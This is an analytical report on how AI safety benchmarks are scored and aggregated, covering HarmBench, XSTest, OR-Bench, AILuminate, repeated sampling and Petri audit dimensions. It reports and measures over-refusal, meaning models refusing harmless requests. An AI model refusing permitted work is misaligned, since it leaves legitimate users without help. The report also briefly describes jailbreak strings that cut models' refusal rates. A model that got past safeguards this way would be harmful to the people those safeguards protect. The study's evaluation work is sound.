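| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

GPT-5's total is 14 points higher than Grok 4's, and HarmBench accounts for almost 12 of those points. Scores on the other four benchmarks are so close to the maximum that they barely separate these AI models. Comparing the totals therefore mostly means comparing HarmBench scores divided by five, so how to interpret the totals depends heavily on what HarmBench measures.

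### Three request types and seven harm topics

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 400 text requests that most people would not want a public AI model to fulfil. It labels each request by the topic of the harm, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and by type. Standard requests ask for something harmful outright. Contextual requests come with background material, such as a profile of a voter to go with a request for an email persuading her that an election was rigged. Copyright requests ask for copyrighted text.

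Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether an AI model's HarmBench score measures one thing, its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used the responses of 81 AI models in HELM Safety and counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top mark. After they dropped two items, 398 remained: 199 standard, 99 contextual and 100 copyright. The average pass rate was 67%. On the three other sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, it was 92% to 94%, which left too little variation to analyse.

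They fitted several IRT models to 80% of the pass-or-fail results and predicted the hidden 20%, using five different random splits. Some models had a single ability for all items. Others had a separate ability for each request type or each harm topic, and allowed those abilities to correlate.

The researchers judged the predictions by log-loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over the hidden results, where $p$ is the probability the statistical model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. Giving the actual result a probability of 90% produces a loss of 0.11, while 50% produces 0.69 and 10% produces 2.30. Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every item and every AI model would give an average loss of about 0.63.

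The last column of the table converts each log-loss back into a typical probability (the geometric mean). The 1PL simplifies the two-parameter IRT model (2PL) by giving all items the same discrimination. The 3PL extends the 2PL with a minimum chance of passing for each item, however weak the AI model is.

| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden results | Typical probability given to the actual result |
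|---|---|---|
| One ability, 2PL | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| One ability, 1PL | 0.330 | 71.9% |
| One ability, 3PL | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Three request types, 1PL | 0.263 | 76.9% |
| Three request types, 2PL | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| Seven harm topics, 2PL | 0.255 | 77.5% |

The 2PL with one ability is a poor baseline, probably because the fitting procedure failed to find good values. The 2PL includes the 1PL as a special case, so it should fit the training results at least about as well. But a rough calculation from the published figures puts its log-loss on those results at 0.47, compared with 0.31 for the 1PL. Using 0.470 as the baseline would therefore greatly overstate how much the extra abilities help.

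The best version with one ability is the 3PL, at 0.322. Using separate abilities for the three request types lowers this by 0.064 and gives better results in all five random splits. A well-fitted 2PL with one ability might have narrowed the gap, but the 1PL is much easier to fit, and it improves by about the same amount with three abilities instead of one, from 0.330 to 0.263.

Using the seven harm topics instead of the three subscores adds only another 0.003 to the gain, which is less than the variation between splits. For HarmBench, three subscores therefore provide nearly all the improvement in prediction, and publishing seven mainly gives readers more numbers to interpret.

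*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also found little separation between harm topics on another benchmark. The researchers sent 3,150 harmful requests in 18 categories to 61 AI model configurations, many of them the same model at different sampling settings. The largest eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second, so models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others. On a second benchmark the ratio was 3.3, barely above the researchers' minimum of 3 for treating safety as a single dimension.

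A model's refusal score can depend on how a request is written. Kaiyom and colleagues repeated HarmBench with strings of characters added to the requests to get past a model's safeguards. Without the strings, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.91 and GPT-4o mini 0.85. With them, Claude 3 Haiku fell to 0.63 and GPT-4o mini only to 0.77, which reversed their order. Both models are old, but their results show that a score on plain requests can be a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks.

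A single ability score per AI model still predicts HarmBench results well. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page fits a 1PL model to the same leaderboard data and reports an AUC of 0.924 on hidden results. Some of that accuracy comes from knowing which items are hard for every AI model, but a HarmBench total does help predict how an AI model will respond. It is less useful for predicting which kinds of request the AI model will refuse.

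### Copyright requests stand apart

The statistical model with three abilities also estimates the correlations between them. Standard and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but copyright correlates at only 0.451 with standard requests and 0.603 with contextual ones. Among the seven topics, copyright correlates with the others at 0.34 to 0.64, while most other pairs correlate between 0.65 and 0.85.

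These figures allow a rough version of Haberman's test, which Stewart and colleagues did not run. If true scores have the same spread in all three request types, even a noise-free HarmBench total would have a PRMSE of only about 0.52 for copyright, compared with 0.83 for contextual requests and 0.86 for standard ones. A subscore with 100 items reaches a reliability of 0.84 even if each item's reliability is just 0.05. So all three subscores probably have added value in this pool, and the copyright subscore should pass the test by a wide margin.

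The total can therefore hide what most people would consider a large difference in safety. An AI model that fails all 100 of HarmBench's copyright items but refuses all 300 other requests would score 75%. So would a model that passes every copyright item but complies with 100 of the other 300 requests, including some about weapons and cybercrime.

Both ways of labelling the items separate copyright from everything else, so this one division could account for much of the improvement in prediction. To check, Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and compared a 2PL with one ability to a 2PL with separate abilities for standard and contextual requests. The second model reduced the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, less than a quarter of the earlier gain, and raised the typical probability given to the actual result from about 74.6% to 75.7%. The improvement appeared in all five splits,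 so the difference between standard and contextual requests is probably real, but it is small. The researchers say it doesn't establish two distinct attributes.

Stewart and colleagues think copyright differs from the other categories because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the AI model memorised it during training. A model that never refused would still fail to reproduce a song it had never learned. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these data. A test could check whether models that know fewer of the texts have higher copyright scores, after accounting for how often they refuse other requests.

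The scoring could also make copyright look like a separate ability, even if memorisation had nothing to do with it. Mazeika and colleagues originally detected copied text with a program that compares the response with the protected work. HELM Safety instead uses the same two AI judges for copyright items as for items about bombs. If those judges mark down paraphrases, for example, an AI model that habitually paraphrases will fail many copyright items together.

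### Items on which developers differ

The audit also looked for items that AI models from one developer pass more often than equally capable AI models from another. Psychometricians call this pattern differential item functioning and check for it to find exam items that may be unfair to a group of examinees. If HarmBench measured a single tendency to refuse, two AI models with the same tendency should have the same chance of passing an item, whoever made them.

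Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 AI models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic into three bands by estimated ability, then compared the two developers' pass rates on each item within each band. They flagged an item only if the gap between developers was larger than the largest gap in 95% of 5,000 simulated datasets in which the developer had no effect. They flagged 13 items when they matched models on a single ability, but only one when they matched them separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability.

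A total that mixes different abilities can produce such flags by itself. Suppose one developer's AI models are better on copyright requests and another's are better on standard requests. If a model from each has the same total, the first will do better than expected on copyright items and the second on standard ones. Matching the models on copyright ability alone removes the flags from the copyright items.

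But this matching can also remove a difference that matters. The researchers estimated copyright ability from the same items they were testing, so a developer's real advantage on those items becomes part of the estimate. They warn that the fall from 13 to 1 doesn't show that the developers are alike. Results with a more lenient cut-off support that warning. When each item had its own 5% cut-off, the count fell from 94 to 50, still above the 20 or so of 398 items that should be flagged by chance.

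The original 13 are uncertain too, because AI models from one developer aren't independent of one another. The comparison is a reasonable argument for splitting the total score, but a weaker one than the evidence from prediction.

### How much depends on the judge's instructions

A safety subscore depends on the judge as well as the AI model being tested. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) changed only the judge's instructions, using the same responses from six AI models to the 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response under 12 sets of instructions, all of which defined harm as specific information that someone could use to carry out the harmful act.

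The instructions told the judge to assess either each claim separately or the response as a whole, and some also gave the judge the role of an expert. Zhang worded each combination in three different ways. The wording mattered most. For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful was 15.3% with one version and 33.3% with another that used the same method and the same kind of expert role. Across all 12 sets of instructions, the share ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

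The table shows how far the harmful rate in each topic moved between the most lenient and the strictest instructions.

| Topic | Items | Average rate judged harmful | Range across instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
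| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

Copyright makes up a quarter of the items, so a 39.6-point range in that category can move the overall rate by 9.9 points. Averaged over the six AI models, the overall rate ranged from about 5.7% to 17.6%, a difference of 11.9 points. Copyright therefore probably causes most of the instability in the total. Zhang suggests that copyright responses are often ambiguous, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful.

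Rewording the judge's instructions also changed some rankings. Under one set of instructions, the judge classified 5.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses and 7.9% of GLM-5's as harmful. Under another, the figures were 16.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.0% for GLM-5, which made GLM-5 look safer. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe of the six models under all 12 sets, so large differences between models remained when the wording changed.

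Rerunning the same items with the same judge and instructions would miss this kind of error. A copyright subscore could be highly reliable across items and still change by tens of points when someone rewrites the judge's instructions. This subscore is worth publishing separately because it is the most distinct from the rest of HarmBench, but it also depends most on how the judge works, so readers shouldn't rely on a single version of it.

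Zhang's results don't show which instructions are right, because no humans labelled the disputed responses. The main results also came from only one judge, which was one of the six AI models under test. The harassment score was stable only because that judge found nothing harmful in any of the responses. HELM Safety uses different judges and a five-point scale, so its copyright scores may be more stable or less stable than Zhang's.

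### Eight benchmarks and three factors

HarmBench contains only harmful requests. Safety testers also want to know whether an AI model answers harmless requests and tells the truth. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks that together cover harmful requests, harmless requests and truthfulness. For each benchmark, they used a separate IRT model to estimate each AI model's ability, scaled so that a higher ability always meant doing better by that benchmark's own rules. They ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models that had a valid score for every item.

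One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. In the capability leaderboard that Zhu analysed, the first principal component alone explained 79%. The researchers kept three factors and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
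| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | AI model trained as a judge | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness, at the opposite end |
| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Program that measures similarity between texts | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
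| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |

The evidence for more than one factor is strong. A statistical model with one factor fitted the correlations badly, and a separate analysis of the individual items also rejected a model with a single ability. When the researchers used the item analysis to predict the responses of AI models left out of the fitting, the average log-loss per response fell from 0.416 with one ability to 0.394 with two and 0.384 with three, by a rough calculation from their figures. A fourth ability lowered it only to 0.380.

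The exact number is less certain, because one form of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues firmly conclude that there are at least two abilities and treat the third as additional structure.

The names of the factors are also uncertain. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, yet they are spread across all three factors. Do-Not-Answer, which tests refusal, is on the same factor as TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness. The factors match the benchmarks' scoring methods much better than their subjects. All the benchmarks on the refusal factor use an AI model as the judge. The two on the contextual harm factor are the only ones scored by matching set phrases, so an AI model that refuses in unusual words could lose points on both. Some of the separation between the factors may therefore come from the scoring methods rather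 than the AI models' behaviour. Researchers could test this by scoring all the responses with one method and repeating the analysis.

The most important result is within the refusal factor, and the scoring method can't easily explain it. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so the two benchmarks largely duplicate each other. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at −0.67 to −0.77, so AI models that refuse a larger share of harmful requests also tend to refuse a larger share of harmless ones.

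### How an average hides opposite profiles

This negative correlation is a problem for any total that averages the two behaviours. For example, two hypothetical AI models might each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model C | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| AI model D | 55% | 95% | 75% |

AI model C refuses to help almost half of its legitimate users, while AI model D helps with almost half of the harmful requests. A company that runs a public chatbot for teenagers would probably prefer C. A company whose malware analysts would use the model behind the company's own filters might prefer D. Neither company could make this choice from the total score alone.

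The average measures how well an AI model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 50%, and so would one that answered everything. C and D distinguish the two equally well and differ only in how cautious they are. A reader needs both subscores to see that difference.

Haberman's test makes the loss easy to calculate. Suppose the two true subscores have the same spread and correlate at −0.7, and each subscore has a reliability of 0.9. Each true subscore's squared correlation with the true total is then only 0.15. Much of the real variation cancels out in the total while the noise doesn't, so the total's reliability drops to 0.73. The total's PRMSE for each subscore is 0.15 × 0.73, or 0.11, against 0.9 for the subscore itself. Both subscores therefore pass the test, which most exam subscores fail because the total predicts them so well.

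When a total score is near 100%, however, the subscores can't differ much. HELM Safety includes *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them, such as a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. If each response were scored simply as right or wrong, an AI model that answered everything would score 56% and one that refused everything would score 44%. The six AI models in the first table scored between 95% and 99%. A model at 97% can have made only about 14 errors. Even if all of them were refusals of safe prompts, it refused fewer than 6% of the safe prompts.

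The weight given to each score in a total can matter as much as the scores themselves. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error for 21 AI models with public weights. The table shows the OR-Bench results for four of these models and the average of each model's two success rates.

| AI model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Average success |
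|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 85.0% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 73.8% |

When the scores on harmful and harmless requests are weighted equally, Llama-3-8B is 9 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1-7B. But OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless requests and only 600 harmful ones. A total that counted every request equally would give Llama-3-8B about 89% and DeepSeek-R1-7B about 99.5%, even though DeepSeek-R1-7B responds unsafely to almost a third of the harmful requests.

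Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raises the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from −0.18 to 0.78. The average of the three scores then measures strictness consistently, but it should not be called a safety score, because an AI model gains points by refusing harmless requests. The researchers use the result to argue that any combined score contains a choice about how much each kind of error matters, and that its publisher has to justify that choice.

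### Is the trade-off inevitable?

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that AI models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. Its harmless requests are harmful ones rewritten to be safe. Its hard subset, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used, contains the harmless requests that several of the largest or newest models had refused. These requests are close to the border between harmless and harmful, where extra caution causes the most mistakes, so the trade-off may be weaker for ordinary requests.

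Al Hasan and Biswas found no such link. Across their 21 AI models, the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of answering harmful ones correlated at −0.03. This figure can be compared directly with the −0.67 to −0.77 above, because reversing both scores doesn't change their correlation. If the 21 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.46 to 0.41, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies.

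The choice of AI models is a more likely explanation. Among models that are equally good at recognising harm, the more cautious ones refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike, which produces a trade-off. But models also differ in how well they recognise harm. In the table above, for example, Qwen-2.5-7B is better than Airavata-7B on both measures. A group of models with many such differences can show no overall correlation, even if making any one of them more cautious would produce a trade-off. Many of the 21 models also gave almost no unsafe answers to harmful requests, and with so little variation, a correlation is hard to detect.

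*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested what happens when only AI models' caution changes, by strengthening the internal signals associated with refusal and measuring the responses at each strength. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at moderate strengths and closed as the signals grew stronger, because the models ended up refusing nearly everything.

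Developers can improve both rates by changing how they train an AI model. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, instead of deciding only whether to refuse. OpenAI reports that this made the AI model safer and more helpful than refusal-based training did, especially for requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. A benchmark that awards points only for refusing could miss this improvement, since a safe partial answer isn't a refusal.

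The trade-off still appears in new models. Anthropic reports that, in tests of cyber-related coding, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. A security company deciding whether to switch would need both rates, because an average of the two could rise, fall or stay the same depending on how they are weighted.

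## Hazard grades and audit dimensions in safety testing

The safety benchmarks described so far mostly serve to compare AI models. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know whether it fails rarely enough in absolute terms. For severe harms, that may mean at most once in a thousand requests. Such low rates are hard to measure for a single category, because a test with a few hundred prompts will often find no failures even when the true rate is several times the acceptable one.

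### AILuminate's five grades

AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and universities. It gives each AI system (a model plus any filters around it) an overall grade and a grade for each of 12 hazards. The hazards include child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, and unqualified professional advice.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the MLCommons safety benchmark. Its official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Half imitate users who ask outright for something harmful, and the rest imitate users who know a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of AI models checks whether each response violates the benchmark's rules. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed the benchmark as version 1.0 with 12,000 official prompts, although it had added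 other languages and a draft test of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a system's safeguards).

A system's score $S$ is the percentage of its responses that violate the rules. Four of the five grades depend on how this compares with the score of a reference system:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{unsafe}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%, \qquad S^* = \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, then uses the worse of their scores. It does this for each hazard and for the total. The last column of the table shows what the grades would mean for a hazard on which the reference violates the rules 20 times in 1,000.

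| Grade | Requirement | Violations in 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the rules | 0–1 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate | 2–10 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate | 11–29 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference's rate | 30–59 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate | 60 or more |

A relative grade can make a system sound much safer than it is. The next table uses the cut-offs from MLCommons' draft Chinese practice test, *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*. The reference rate is twice the Very Good cut-off.

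| Hazard | Reference's violation rate | Cut-off for Very Good | Cut-off for Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 60% | 29.8% | 89.5% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 46% | 22.8% | 68.4% |
| Intellectual property | 43% | 21.5% | 64.5% |
| Hate | 33% | 16.5% | 49.4% |
| Defamation | 32% | 16.0% | 48.0% |

On this test, a system could give violating responses to 29% of the prompts about weapons such as nerve gas and still earn a Very Good. No system could earn a Poor for that hazard, because three times the reference's rate is more than 100%. The test was a draft, and rates this high may partly reflect judges that flag too many responses. Still, a hazard grade means little to someone who doesn't know the reference's rate.

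Excellent is the only absolute grade, and none of the 15 systems from 2024 in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* earned it overall. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. MLCommons' later *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covered 39 systems and also gave none an Excellent for safety. Its cut-off for Very Good was 7.7%, 77 times the 0.1% threshold for Excellent.

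### How many clean prompts 0.1% requires

Suppose a system gives no violating responses to $n$ prompts. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. To put the limit at 0.1%, a tester needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.001)} \approx 2{,}995$$

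prompts without a single violation. A good approximation is that the upper limit equals 3 divided by the number of prompts. A clean result on the 1,000 prompts for one hazard therefore puts the limit at about 0.3%, three times the Excellent threshold. A clean result on all 12,000 puts the limit for the total at 0.025%.

The wording of the threshold also matters with so few prompts. Ghosh and colleagues define Excellent as at most 0.1% violations in one place and less than 0.1% in another. One violation in 1,000 is exactly 0.1%, so the first definition allows one violation per hazard and the second allows none. The table shows how often a system would earn an Excellent for one hazard under each definition.

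| True violation rate | Chance of Excellent if one violation is allowed | Chance of Excellent if none is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 91% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 41% | 14% |
| 0.3% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.7% |

With 1,000 prompts, any cut-off for an Excellent grade will sometimes pass systems that fail too often or reject systems that qualify. Under the lenient definition, a system that fails at twice the permitted rate has a 41% chance of an Excellent. Under the strict definition, a system that fails at half the permitted rate has a 39% chance of missing it.

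The total covers enough prompts to support a claim that a system's violation rate is below 0.1%. A system could give up to six violating responses in 12,000 and still have an upper limit below that rate. But the total doesn't show which hazards the violations involve. If a system gave 12 violating responses, all to prompts about child sexual exploitation, its overall rate would be 0.1%, but its rate for that hazard would be 1.2%. The total also gives every violation equal weight, whether it is instructions for a chemical weapon or financial advice without a disclaimer.

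To show a violation rate below 0.1% for each of the 12 hazards, MLCommons would need about 36,000 prompts with no violations, three times as many as it has. Adding the 1,000 practice prompts for each hazard would lower the limit from 0.3% to 0.15%. But developers can get the practice prompts, so a clean result on them is weaker evidence.

These limits are also a best case, because the formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Ghosh and colleagues let suppliers write some prompts as variants of others, and a system that handles one variant well will probably handle the rest well. The limits apply only to requests like those in the test. When MLCommons added jailbreaks, 35 of the 39 systems dropped by at least one grade.

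### How the judges' errors affect the grades

Ghosh and colleagues wanted the judges to miss as few violations as possible, even though that meant flagging many harmless responses. This makes an Excellent grade very hard to earn. If the judges wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable responses, a perfectly safe system would appear to have about 10 violations per 1,000 prompts.

The judges' mistakes affect the relative grades less, because the judges make the same kind of mistake with the reference. But the mistakes still move every ratio towards 1. For example, a system with a true rate of 0.5% has a quarter of the violations of a reference with a true rate of 2%, which is well within the Very Good range. If the judges wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable responses, the two scores would be about 2.5% and 4.0%, so the ratio would rise to 0.63 and the system's grade would fall to Good.

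Human reviewers could correct most of these errors by checking every flagged response, which would be a few dozen per hazard for a fairly safe system. Ghosh and colleagues list this as a measure MLCommons has not adopted. Reviewers could also check which hazard each response belongs to. Currently, if a prompt about defamation leads a system to help with a crime, the violation counts under defamation.

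### Asking the same thing a hundred times

AI models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on the first attempt and comply on the second. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, studied what testers miss when they sample only a few responses. The April study used about 225 prompts, five per category, based on AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark whose categories come from regulations and policies.

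Broadwater first collected three responses to each prompt from GPT-4o and three smaller AI models, at temperature 0 (the least random setting). 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Three of the models failed in 7% to 11% of responses, and the fourth failed in 31.9%. Broadwater then collected 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8.

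Many prompts that had looked safe now failed some of the time, even at temperature 0. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 responses. AI models with similar category scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two, and some models changed places in the ranking.

The formula for AILuminate explains why three responses show so little about a single prompt.

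| Responses, all acceptable | 95% upper limit on the prompt's failure rate | Chance of this result if the prompt fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |

Broadwater concludes that tests with few samples systematically underestimate failure. This is true of the number of prompts that fail at least once, which can only grow as a tester collects more responses, but not of the average failure rate. Three random responses give a noisier estimate of that rate than 100 do, but the estimate isn't too low on average.

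The twofold differences may not come entirely from the extra samples either, because the category scores use a different scale. A safe response scores 1, a refusal or partial compliance scores 0.5, and an unsafe response scores 0. Suppose one AI model refuses 20% of the time and is unsafe 5% of the time, while another refuses 10% of the time and is unsafe 10% of the time. Both score 0.85, although the second is unsafe twice as often, and extra sampling would not separate their scores. Broadwater acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly equivalent.

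Repeated sampling also does little for the precision of a category score that uses only five prompts. If a category has $m$ prompts with $N$ responses each, the variance of its failure rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mN}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of failure rates between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of responses to the same prompt. For example, suppose a model fails 10% of the time on the average prompt in a category, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between prompts. With five prompts and three responses each, the standard error is about 10.6 points. With 100 responses each, it is still 9.0 points. With the same 500 responses spread across 500 different prompts, it would be 1.3 points.

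Repeated sampling is more useful for finding out whether a particular dangerous request ever succeeds, which matters because users can try again. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### Petri's 38 dimensions

AILuminate and AIR-BENCH can find only failures that their prompts test for. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, searches more widely. One AI model, the auditor, holds a conversation with the model under test. Another, the judge, then rates the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 38 default dimensions, such as cooperation with misuse, deception of the user and sycophancy.

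In *When No Benchmark Exists* (May 2026), Gautam, Schwall and colleagues tested which of these dimensions can be used to compare AI models. They had no correct answers to check the ratings against, so they used two pairs of models with known differences. One pair was a 9-billion-parameter model and an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the internal signal that triggers refusals but keeps most other abilities. The other pair was a 4-billion-parameter model and a 35-billion-parameter model, both with their refusals intact.

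Each AI model went through the same eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law ten times. A dimension counted as responsive if the average ratings in a pair differed by at least 0.5 points and the difference was statistically significant.

| Result | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Never fired | 13 |
| Fired in under 5% of transcripts | 8 |
| Fired more often but did not respond to either difference | 3 |
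| Responded only to the removal of refusals | 4 |
| Responded only to size | 4 |
| Responded to both | 6 |

Not all of the 14 responsive dimensions measure safety. The general rating "concerning" almost perfectly separated AI models with refusals from their abliterated copies, which had refusals removed, with an AUC of at least 0.99 at every size tested. "Unprompted bizarre behaviour" responded to size but not to the removal of refusals. The choice of judge explained at least as much of the variation in "admirable" scores as the choice of AI model did. The 14 dimensions also overlap, since four principal components accounted for 80% of their variance. A safety profile that listed all 38 dimensions would therefore include many uninformative scores and several redundant ones.

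But the 13 dimensions that detected nothing may be useful elsewhere, because the experiment gave them few chances to detect anything. Each AI model produced only 80 transcripts, ten for each of eight scenarios. Even if all 80 were independent, a behaviour that never appeared could still occur in up to 3.7% of such conversations. The real limit is higher, because the ten runs of each scenario are similar.

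A dimension can also only detect behaviour that the scenarios make possible. One for sabotaging a software project, for example, would probably detect nothing in a conversation about Norwegian health rules but become important once the AI model can edit code. The AI models in the test were fairly small, and a larger one might do things that they couldn't. Abliteration removes refusals without making an AI model more inclined to, for example, resist being shut down, so a dimension for that behaviour could work perfectly and still show no change.

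A judge can also miss what is in the transcript. Gautam and colleagues tested this with their own auditing tool, SimpleAudit, using GPT-5's ratings as the standard. The smallest judge gave a mild or passing rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated severe. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%.

### Whether to report a category that doesn't separate AI models

A category in which all AI models look alike doesn't help anyone rank them and can mislead. Suppose the true violation rates of AI systems for one severe hazard are spread evenly between 0.05% and 0.15%, and each system gets 1,000 prompts. The worst system fails three times as often as the best, but the subscore's reliability is only about 0.08, because the noise is more than three times as large as the real differences. Raising the reliability to 0.8 would take about 48,000 prompts. With 1,000, a buyer who prefers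 a system with no violations to one with two is mostly rewarding luck. A long row of zeros can also reassure readers about behaviours that the models had no chance to show in the test.

Although it takes many prompts to show that one system fails more often than another, a single case is enough to show that a system can fail. If a system once gives instructions for making a nerve agent, and a chemist confirms that they would work, the developer has found a gap in the safeguards, regardless of how reliable the weapons subscore is. Even a failure rate of 0.1% matters at scale, since a million such requests would produce about 1,000 violating responses. A developer who drops a category that shows no failures would also get no warning if a later version started to fail there.

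An average score can hide severe failures even when they are fairly common. SimpleAudit rates each scenario from 0, the most severe failure, to 4, and converts the average to a scale of 0 to 100. In a test with 36 scenarios, an AI model rated 3 on all of them scores 75, and so does one rated 4 on 27 scenarios and 0 on the other nine. Gautam and colleagues therefore report the share of scenarios rated 0 separately.

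The average score and the share of critical failures favored different models in a comparison of Borealis and Gemma 3, two candidates for use in Norwegian public services. On scenarios about the Norwegian language, the 27-billion-parameter version of Borealis scored 1.6 points higher than Gemma 3 on average, but its share of critical failures was also 3.8 points higher. Both gaps are small, but an agency that looked only at the average would not know that Borealis's critical failures needed checking.

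Such categories probably belong in the report but not in the ranking. A developer can publish the number of failures, the number of prompts and the upper limit on the failure rate, for example "0 violations in 1,000 prompts, so probably below 0.3%". This avoids presenting a clean result as proof of safety. MLCommons similarly warns with its French results that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can reveal a weakness but can't show that a system has none.

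People need to confirm the failures in that count, especially when failures are rare. If a system's true violation rate is 0.1% and the judges wrongly flag 1% of acceptable responses, they will flag about 11 responses in 1,000, only one of which will be a real violation.

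## What testing standards ask for and what AI benchmarks report

Educational testing has written rules for publishing subscores. In the United States, the main ones are in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) has published the *Standards* since 1966 together with the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA), according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The table lists the rules in the 2014 edition that matter most for subscores.

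| Standard | What test developers should provide |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | The reliability or precision of every score that people will interpret, including each subscore |
| 1.14 | Evidence that separate scores are reliable and distinct, and reasons for how any total combines them |
| 2.4 | The precision of the difference, including its standard error, when people will compare two scores |
| 1.15 | Evidence for any conclusion drawn from a few items, and a warning against conclusions the developer doesn't recommend |
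| 2.7 | When people judge the answers, evidence that the judges agree and that examinees perform consistently |

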